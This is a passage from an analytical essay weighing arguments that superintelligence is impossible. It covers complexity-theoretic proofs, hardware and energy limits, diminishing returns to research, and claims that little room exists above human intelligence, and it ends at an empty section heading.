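The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof is about something other than human behaviour. In the description of Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble anything people do, so a method that learned human behaviour well might fail on them. If it did, it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

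The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. He compares the error to calling a particular SAT problem hard because SAT is hard in general, when it might be a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved quickly.

He also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already learn. Nothing in the proof depends on *D* being about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine could learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas intractability is about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. A program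 can easily learn to separate bright images from dark ones by their average brightness, however large the images are, and the proof would rule that out too.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed in defence of the theorem that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows distributions unlike anything people would produce, such as one in which ungrammatical strings of words are as common as sentences.

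To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. That would require a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which the paper doesn't provide. A superintelligence also needn't be human-like. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. The theorem could be restated with correct answers in place of human ones, but then someone would have to show that correct answers to useful questions are hard to learn.

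Another possible repair to the argument is that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input so much that nobody knows how to learn them from inputs and outputs alone. One example is SHA-256, which cryptographers use to produce short fingerprints of files. The engineer Ken Shirriff worked through part of it by hand in 2014. Human behaviour could therefore include patterns that are too hard to learn from examples.

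Guerzhoy replies that the data might also include people's intermediate steps, or code for the same algorithm, which would make learning much easier. For example, the full description of SHA-256 is public. Someone could make the task impossible by hiding such information, but a person without it would also fail.

His remaining objection is about inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in any corner. A method whose biases suited human behaviour might likewise succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such biases, but nobody has proved that they can't. He presents this as something a repaired proof would have to address, not as an error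 in the existing one.

A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij similarly qualifies the claim, describing the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network.

In their June 2026 article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion and write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They don't discuss Guerzhoy's objections. In a footnote to the preprint, they allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and restrict the theorem to performance across all domains. That would explain why networks can classify photographs. But the proof doesn't distinguish between one domain and many, so it gives no reason to think that learning one is easy and learning many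 is impossible.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Guerzhoy's point about biases is related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Suppose that four boxes each contain a black or a white ball, and all 16 arrangements are equally likely. Someone opens three and finds only black balls. Two arrangements are still possible, one with a black ball in the last box and one with a white, so "black" is no better a guess than "white".

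Averaged over all possible problems in the same way, no learning method beats guessing on unseen cases. Brcic and Yampolskiy connect this result to the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. If someone had filled all four boxes from a bag of mostly black balls, "black" would be the better guess, but no one can prove from the three open boxes that such a bag exists.

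The theorems apply to people too, so if they ruled out machine learning, they would also rule out human learning. They show that a learner needs assumptions that fit its surroundings, but not that a machine couldn't have better assumptions than people do. Most of the problems the theorems average over have no pattern, and a machine could do far better than people on the problems that do have patterns without changing the average.

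The Ingenia theorem describes a different obstacle. Ingenia knows that some short program fits the data, and with unlimited computation that would be enough. Suppose that one program of at most 1,000 bits is always right. Ingenia could test every program of that length or less and keep one that gets all the examples right. A program that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time passes *m* random tests with probability below 0.99<sup>*m*</sup>, and there are about 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs. To be 99 per cent sure that no such program gets through, Ingenia would need about

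(1,000 × ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.01 ≈ 70,000 examples.

Ingenia could easily collect 70,000 examples but could not feasibly test 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs, so the obstacle in this case is computation, not a shortage of data.

### Children and evolution

Children do something close to Ingenia's task. In less than 20 years, a child learns human-like behaviour from examples of what other people do, along with practice and correction. Children could not do this if no fast procedure could.

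Van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss this case. They could reasonably reply that a child isn't a blind learner, because evolution has shaped the child's brain. But they would then be accepting Guerzhoy's point that learning human behaviour is feasible with the right biases. Engineers would have to find biases as good as a child's, and the theorem doesn't show that they can't.

Evolution had to find those biases, and it had far too little time to find them by blind search. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10<sup>39</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> cells have ever lived on Earth. Even if every cell had tested a different design, they would have tried at most about 2<sup>133</sup> designs, enough to cover every string of 133 bits, while the human genome contains about six billion bits. Natural selection didn't have to search all the possibilities because it could keep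 a small improvement and build on it.

Evolution is still not a strict counterexample to the theorem, because it didn't have to match a given set of behaviours and could have produced a different kind of intelligence. But anyone trying to build a superintelligence has the same freedom, since the system doesn't have to behave like a person.

### Whether finding proofs is inherently hard

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, make a separate argument that has nothing to do with imitating people. They think that settling open questions in mathematics will remain hard for any computer, however advanced. In outline, the argument is:

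1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The theory of computation accurately measures how hard this is, by classifying the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof from accepted axioms.
3. No algorithm can solve that problem for every statement.
4. So finding proofs is inherently hard for people and machines alike.

The third step still allows a computer to find proofs. It can list all possible proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find a proof of a statement if one exists. If none exists, the search will run forever, and no general method can identify every such case. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with proof length, so even a search that is certain to succeed may take far too long.

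The second step is easier to question, because it measures difficulty across all statements in a formal language. Mathematicians choose questions that look interesting and that known ideas might solve, and these could be much easier or harder than the classification suggests. Dean and Naibo claim only that the classification gives at least some indication of the difficulty mathematicians face.

Dean and Naibo test their thesis on three successes of automated mathematics. In 1996 William McCune's theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s. In 2016 a SAT solver settled a question about colouring whole numbers. More recently, a large language model combined with other software improved a bound in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Dean and Naibo describe all three as refined forms of brute-force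 search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They add that such searches can decide only statements with a simple logical form, such as a claim that there is some finite object that a computer can check. Their examples end in 2024, and AI developers have since reported many other kinds of proof.

Their conclusion is compatible with superintelligence. They think proofs are hard for computers "for essentially the same reason" as for people, so the argument doesn't limit how far computers could outdo people. Suppose the best mathematicians would settle 10 of 1,000 open questions in a decade and a machine would settle 500. Finding proofs would still be inherently hard, since the machine would leave 500 questions open, but it would be 50 times as productive as the mathematicians.

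*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) faces the same difficulty with a different limit. It applies incompleteness results to language models but grants that human reasoning, if modelled in the same way, has the same limit.

### NP-hard problems that machines solve well

A colouring problem solved in 2016 shows how much a search can gain from structure. The problem is whether someone can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are 2<sup>7,825</sup> ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, a figure with more than 2,300 digits, yet their computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. When part of a colouring leads to a contradiction,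 a modern SAT solver finds the combination of colours that caused it and skips every other colouring that contains that combination. Chip designers use such solvers on problems with millions of variables.

The same programs can fail on problems that people find trivial. Anyone can see that 31 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 30 holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with the basic form of reasoning behind most solvers, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes. Programs that can count solve the problem easily, so the failure is due to the solvers' method rather than a limit of computers in general.

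Protein folding is a similar case in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures, nevertheless predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. It learned patterns in the proteins that living things make, and didn't solve the NP-hard problem in general. Many of these proteins fold within seconds, so they can't be passing through every possible shape either.

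Van Rooij and Guest could reply that these are narrow tasks and that general intelligence is different. Nobody has shown that all the problems a general intelligence would face are as manageable as protein folding. But people handle a wide range of problems with brains that run on about 20 watts, mostly by settling for answers that are good enough. A machine would have to find better answers than people do, but they wouldn't have to be perfect.

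Complexity theory could still support a more modest sceptical argument, that machines will exceed people but not by much. If the computation a task needs doubles with each unit of size, a million times as much computation lets a machine handle tasks only about 20 units larger. In chess, where a player typically has about 30 legal moves, the same increase lets a program that examines every possibility look only about four turns further ahead. Chess programs still beat the best players easily, partly because a few extra turns can decide a game and partly because good programs ignore most of the possibilities. For this argument to count against superintelligence, the sceptic would have to show that most intellectual work lacks such shortcuts and that handling slightly larger tasks or looking slightly further ahead rarely matters.

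## The argument that hardware, energy and diminishing returns will stop it

If each small gain in ability multiplies the computation a machine needs, developers will eventually run out of chips, electricity or money. Tim Dettmers, who develops methods for running neural networks on less hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that they have almost reached that point. He complains that people who predict superintelligence treat computation as abstract, when it happens in silicon and takes up space, time and energy.

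He writes that moving data around a chip now takes far more resources than doing arithmetic on it. Each equal step of progress also needs exponentially more resources. Better graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, used to make up for this, but their performance for the money peaked around 2018, so he expects only one or two more years of scaling. Software can't help much either, because the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, is close to its physical optimum. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same obstacles, so it could fill gaps in what machines can do but not extend the frontier.

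Dettmers calls superintelligence "a fantasy" because, he says, it assumes that intelligence can improve itself without bound. But machines would be superintelligent if they got well past the best humans, so his premises count against superintelligence only if they also rule that out.

### The cost of moving data

A processor has small memories called caches beside its arithmetic units and larger ones further away. Both use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. On a flat chip, a memory four times as large extends about twice as far, so a signal from its edge takes about twice as long. Dettmers writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance, but this is true of the delay only in a bare wire.

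The delays still matter a great deal for language models. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an H100, a chip that NVIDIA released in 2022. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter from its main memory at about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which takes

(70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) / (3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 0.021 seconds.

The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.00007 seconds at the chip's top speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. As Dettmers points out, this makes large models efficient only for companies with many users.

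A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay objected that he left out analogue hardware such as memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance. Memristors can do some arithmetic where the data is stored, which would avoid much of the data movement. They are still experimental, but Dettmers's argument about data movement is strongest for chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate.

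### Whether chips peaked in 2018

Sales figures contradict the claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, found that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more peak performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's newest generation of chips.

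Dettmers attributes the gains since 2018 to features that designers can add only once, such as lower precision. Chips that once worked with 16-bit numbers now also handle 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations per second. This source of gains will run out, because four bits can be halved only twice. But lower precision doesn't account for all of the recent improvement. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip gains nothing on this measure by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 3.6 times as much per dollar as its A100, from 2020.

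Computation per dollar has followed a similar trend at a fixed precision of 32 bits. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* plots a roughly 100-fold gain between 2008 and 2022, with the steepest rise after 2017. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) states that such figures cover only the purchase price, not electricity and cooling.

Dettmers has a better case on memory, which has to keep up for peak arithmetic to be useful. By Epoch AI's estimate, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the peak performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. But the GB300 reads from memory only about 11 times as fast, at 8 trillion bytes a second against 0.73 trillion, so memory speed per dollar has only doubled in nine years. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones fits four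 times as many parameters into each byte, which raises the gain to eightfold, but most of that comes from lowering precision, and those gains will run out.

Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays only its manufacturing partners, while the price of a GB300 includes NVIDIA's profit. Competition could raise performance per dollar by reducing that profit, without any advance in physics.

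### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers in an essay. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. The best training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak computing speed, and chips running models for users often reach less than 10 per cent.

At 20 per cent, perfect use would multiply the work done by five. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training could add a factor of 1.9, according to the chip maker's own figures in NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. Together these give

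5 × 1.9 = 9.5,

close to the "next order of magnitude", or factor of ten, that Fu expects. Real systems never reach perfect use, so the true gain in training would be smaller. It would also happen only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* makes a similar point about the AI industry, arguing that untapped potential drives its present pace and that some of it will run out.

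Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had much effect. Clusters have since grown, and Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

Capability has kept rising too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. Dettmers's two years run until the end of 2027, so this doesn't yet refute him. The index also can't separate the effects of bigger clusters from those of better methods.

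Making models larger has sometimes been poor value. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, and within months it announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, revised a talk about the massive scale of AI supercomputers that he had given a year earlier, when he worked on Microsoft's training clusters. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that scaling language models will produce human-level AI. His doubt is about that method, and he is looking for another.

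### Whether better software can still help

A transformer alternates between processing each token separately and a step called attention, which lets a token draw on information from earlier ones. Dettmers thinks that any useful processing needs both local calculation and a way to pool distant information, and that the transformer does each in the simplest way. This may explain why the transformer suits the hardware, but he doesn't measure how close it is to the optimum.

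Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size. Dettmers expects only very small gains from such changes. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a later discussion between Dettmers and Fu, mention state-space designs already used in real systems. A network could also make optimal use of its hardware and still learn inefficiently, needing far more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

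Falling prices suggest that software has recently had plenty of room to improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, the remaining factor of roughly three to seven came from better algorithms and from economic forces such as competition. According to the same study, however, much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the highest level of ability has become more expensive to reach.

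Dettmers weakens his own claim when he praises Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that nearly matched the leading models with far fewer resources. He writes that if they innovate "beyond scale" they might build the best model. That would be surprising if software had almost no room left to improve.

He also thinks a superintelligence could do little to improve the software that runs AI models. Fu disagrees, and said on The MAD Podcast that even today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could already help write GPU kernels, the specialised code that controls how a chip performs a calculation. Dettmers (2026), in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, agrees that agents speed up programming but warns that the gains don't extend to everything. He used them to build an email system, timed himself, and found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

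### A rising price with no ceiling

The idea that linear progress needs exponential resources has good support in computing. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso found that linear improvements in performance required exponentially more computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

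In symbols, this pattern is

*A* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *C*,

where *A* is ability, *C* is effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better software), and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold rise in *C* adds the same amount *b*, so ability has no ceiling. A ceiling would require the gains themselves to shrink fast enough, for example by half each time, which is a stronger claim than the one Dettmers makes. What limits ability in this formula is the budget.

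Dettmers believes that GPU improvements used to offset the exponential cost of linear gains, so developers paid roughly linear costs. But spending was already growing exponentially. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch researchers estimated that the computation used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so higher spending contributed more to that growth than better chips did.

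Rising cost gives Dettmers a better reason to expect a slowdown. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost more than the world's annual output, about $115 trillion, within 14 years. Growth in spending has to slow before then, and each tenfold rise in computation will take longer.

| What continues | Growth in computation per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
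| Recent growth in training runs | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| Chip improvement at 49 per cent, with fixed spending | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| Economic growth at 3 per cent, with no better chips | 1.03-fold | 78 years |

If superintelligence needs a million times as much computation, reaching that amount would take about 9 years at the recent pace, 35 years with better chips alone and 470 years with economic growth alone. If nothing improved and the economy stopped growing, scaling up a $1 billion run by that much would cost $10<sup>15</sup>, nearly nine times the world's annual output, which would be practically impossible.

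The same premise can therefore support the conclusion that superintelligence is near, distant or practically impossible, depending on how many tenfold rises are necessary and what keeps growing. Dettmers doesn't estimate how many are necessary. His argument gives reasons to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that the money will run out before machines pass the best humans.

His point about filling gaps doesn't rule out superintelligence either. Machines are already far better than people at some tasks, such as chess, and worse at others. If a machine filled the gaps by overtaking the best humans in one field after another, it would be a superintelligence once few gaps remained. To rule this out, he would have to show that machines will stall below the best humans in many fields.

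### How much room physics leaves

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how far effective compute could rise if human constraints such as regulation are set aside. It divides the possible gains into those from more chips, better chips and better software.

For production, Forethought uses energy as the limit. AI chips consume about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these allow

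100 × 3,000 = 300,000 times as much energy,

or about five orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space that captured all the Sun's energy would add about nine more.

The solar figure is a physical limit rather than a plan. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, so 3,000 times as much would be 60,000 terawatts, about half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Without that factor of 3,000, production has room to grow about 100-fold.

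For chips, Forethought counts operations per joule of energy. It takes from Epoch an estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold, or two orders of magnitude. The larger figure of six comes from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the maximum is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10<sup>13</sup>, so the room left is

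(3 × 10<sup>19</sup>) / 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>6</sup>,

or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could in theory go further.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. Turning two 8-bit inputs into one 8-bit output accounts for eight, and Forethought adds only two for intermediate steps. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information, so conventional circuits would lose more than one of the six orders of magnitude. The estimate also ignores the energy used to move data. A commenter on *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* calls a similar analysis "naive" because moving bits now uses more energy than the logic does.

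The software estimate, about 12 orders of magnitude, is the largest and the least reliable. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about what a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would perform in 30 years. It also assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, a figure extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, the brain would learn 10<sup>5</sup> times more efficiently. Data and algorithms better than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

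The answer depends on each of these assumptions. If GPT-6 needed only 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, two orders of magnitude would disappear. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joe Carlsmith considered estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible, which moves the total by up to two orders of magnitude in either direction. That uncertainty alone widens the range from 9–15 to 7–17. The figure for lifetime learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began, and engineers might need more computation to make up for that.

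Forethought's three estimates add up to about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Both totals are finite, so Forethought agrees with Dettmers that self-improvement cannot continue without limit. But the more modest parts alone, two orders of magnitude from current chip technology and two from a larger share of electricity, would still give developers a 10,000-fold increase without better software.

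### A 20-watt brain and a 946-megawatt site

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI site uses hundreds of megawatts. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached an energy limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support herself and a child with a larger brain. He thinks digital computers are close to "the same limits". But a computer doesn't have to grow in a womb or live on food. Colossus 2 uses as much power as

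946,000,000 / 20 ≈ 47 million brains.

If a computer needed 10,000 times as much energy as a brain to do the same thinking, the site could still run about 4,700 human-level minds.

In a reply to Dettmers, a reader who still expects AGI wrote that today's systems need megawatts to do what the brain does with 40 watts (the usual estimate for the brain is about half that). The comparison suggests that existing methods waste energy, but also that physics allows much more efficient ones.

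AI's inefficiency may come more from how it learns than from its chips. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, only five times Forethought's figure for current chips. With Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, chips could be anywhere from 20 times more efficient than the brain to 500 times less efficient. But in Forethought's comparison, GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn.

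Developers also need to train a model only once, because they can then copy it, which people can't do with what their brains have learned. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days of training uses about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, as much as about 41,000 brains use in 30 years. If 40 million people used the model, the training energy would come to about 5 kilowatt-hours each, not counting the energy to answer their questions.

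Running a human-level system might need very little hardware if someone knew how to build it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75 per cent probability that a single high-end gaming machine from January 2023 would be enough after developers had spent a few years refining the program. This is one author's guess, and it excludes the computation needed for training.

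### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research itself has diminishing returns. He doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which would require rapid growth over many generations of machines. His reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, some stages of research can't go faster, physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. He concludes that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't provided the strong evidence that such an ambitious claim needs.

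The best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts had doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling took, on average, about 15 per cent more effort than the one before.

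Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the research effort grows. Suppose AI systems do all the chip research, and a chip twice as good can run twice as many of them. Each doubling in chip quality then doubles the research effort, while the next doubling needs only 15 per cent more, so progress speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress would slow down if each doubling needed more than twice the effort of the last. The economists' figures for the US economy as a whole are well above that threshold, implying that each doubling of productivity requires eight or nine times the effort of the last. For AI software, the few published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

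Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies even when ideas are plentiful. Suppose a new kind of memory chip takes three years to develop, and one of those years is spent building equipment and testing samples. Infinitely fast thinking would eliminate the other two years, but development would be only three times as fast. Dettmers similarly claims that a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of high-bandwidth memory. This overstates the limit if any of the delay comes from design work, but factories and experiments would still restrict the gain.

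Recent evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Naam (2026) argues the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising, but only at about its earlier rate.

Even if Thorstad is completely right, his argument is about the speed of progress, not the level that machines can eventually reach. Chalmers's case for superintelligence allows decades for each step beyond human level, so it doesn't depend on the rapid growth that Thorstad rejects.

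## The argument that there is little room above human intelligence

Unlike Thorstad, who doubts that machines could improve quickly, other critics doubt that there is much room for improvement above human intelligence. Kevin Kelly and François Chollet deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have far more of than a person. David Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can perform, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

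### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly sees every mind as a mixture of many abilities. He expects machines to beat people at many of them, but he doesn't expect any single machine to do everything better than people.

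Having several scales makes only some comparisons impossible. Suppose Anna scores 5, 8 and 4 for memory, reasoning and planning, Ben scores 7, 6 and 4, and a machine scores 9, 9 and 8. Whether Anna or Ben is smarter depends on how much each ability matters, but the machine is ahead of both in every ability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this point with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who used arguments like Kelly's to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is.

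Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so he expects a general-purpose mind to do each task worse than a machine built for that task. Chess fits this pattern, since a dedicated chess program still beats a language model. But a superintelligence has to outperform people, who are also generalists, rather than specialised machines. A smartphone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it is better than its owner at arithmetic, navigation and remembering telephone numbers. A general program can also run a specialised one when needed, using little computing power. In 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a tournament against human players in Buenos Aires, scoring nine and a half points out of ten.

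*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, traces many human trade-offs to biology. Brains have to save energy and get rid of heat, and human nerve cells are already nearly small enough for random misfiring to disrupt them. Computers have different limits. The reply also points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which would be odd if each ability came at the expense of the rest.

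Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, since he thinks every physical quantity has a limit. But a limit can be far above the current level. The fastest runners reach about 25 miles an hour, and the physical limit, the speed of light, is about 27 million times that. Kelly gives no evidence that the limit of intelligence is close to the human level, and he accepts that the chance of a superhuman AI is above zero.

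Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligent behaviour depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He added that people with extremely high IQs seldom achieve extraordinary things, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. He concluded that its surroundings would soon limit what a better brain could do on its own.

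Intelligence depends on the brain as well as its surroundings. Around 1950 two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. Chollet's evidence about IQ compares people whose brains are much alike, so it can't show what a much larger difference would do. Machines can also share the human environment, since language models learn from the books Chollet has in mind and can use many of the same tools. Chollet was arguing against an intelligence explosion rather than against superintelligence, and in 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills within a stated range of tasks. A machine could score far higher than people on that measure.

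### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's argument, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), accepts that machines can think. In outline it is:

1. A universal computer can do any computation that any other computer can do, given enough time and memory.
2. People are "universal explainers", able to create an explanation of anything that has one.
3. No mind can explain more than everything that has an explanation.
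4. So a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can extend their own speed and memory with computers.

The first premise is standard computer science, but the second is a conjecture. Deutsch supports it by pointing out that people can explain things far outside the conditions they evolved in, such as the insides of stars. He also argues that believing in things forever beyond human understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural. But past success in explaining things doesn't prove that human understanding has no limit. Universal computation doesn't prove it either, because someone can carry out a program without understanding what it does, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

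Even if people are universal explainers in Deutsch's sense, speed and memory can make an enormous difference. People lose to machines at chess, even though anyone who knows the rules could in principle find the perfect move by working through every possible position. At one position per second, working through the roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> positions would take about 10<sup>27</sup> times the age of the universe.

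"Speed" in this argument also includes the quality of the method. A program that sorts a list by comparing every pair of items needs about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons for a billion items, while a well-designed one needs about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Both can sort any list, but the second would be about 17 million times faster on the same computer. Two universal explainers could likewise differ greatly in how many bad ideas they try before they find a good one.

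Memory may matter just as much. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians. A mind that could hold the whole proof at once might notice connections that no single reader would.

Computers can help people keep up, as Deutsch could reply, but the work people still do at human speed limits how much. If that is 1 per cent of a job, the whole job can go at most 100 times faster, however fast the computer is. A machine that did all the work wouldn't have this limit, and at 1,000 times human speed it would get through a 40-year career in about 15 days.

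If Deutsch is right, no machine will ever have an idea that people couldn't follow with unlimited time and help. That would limit how alien a superintelligence could be, but it wouldn't rule one out, because what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence only has to do what people can do, but much faster.

### What chaos and slow experiments limit

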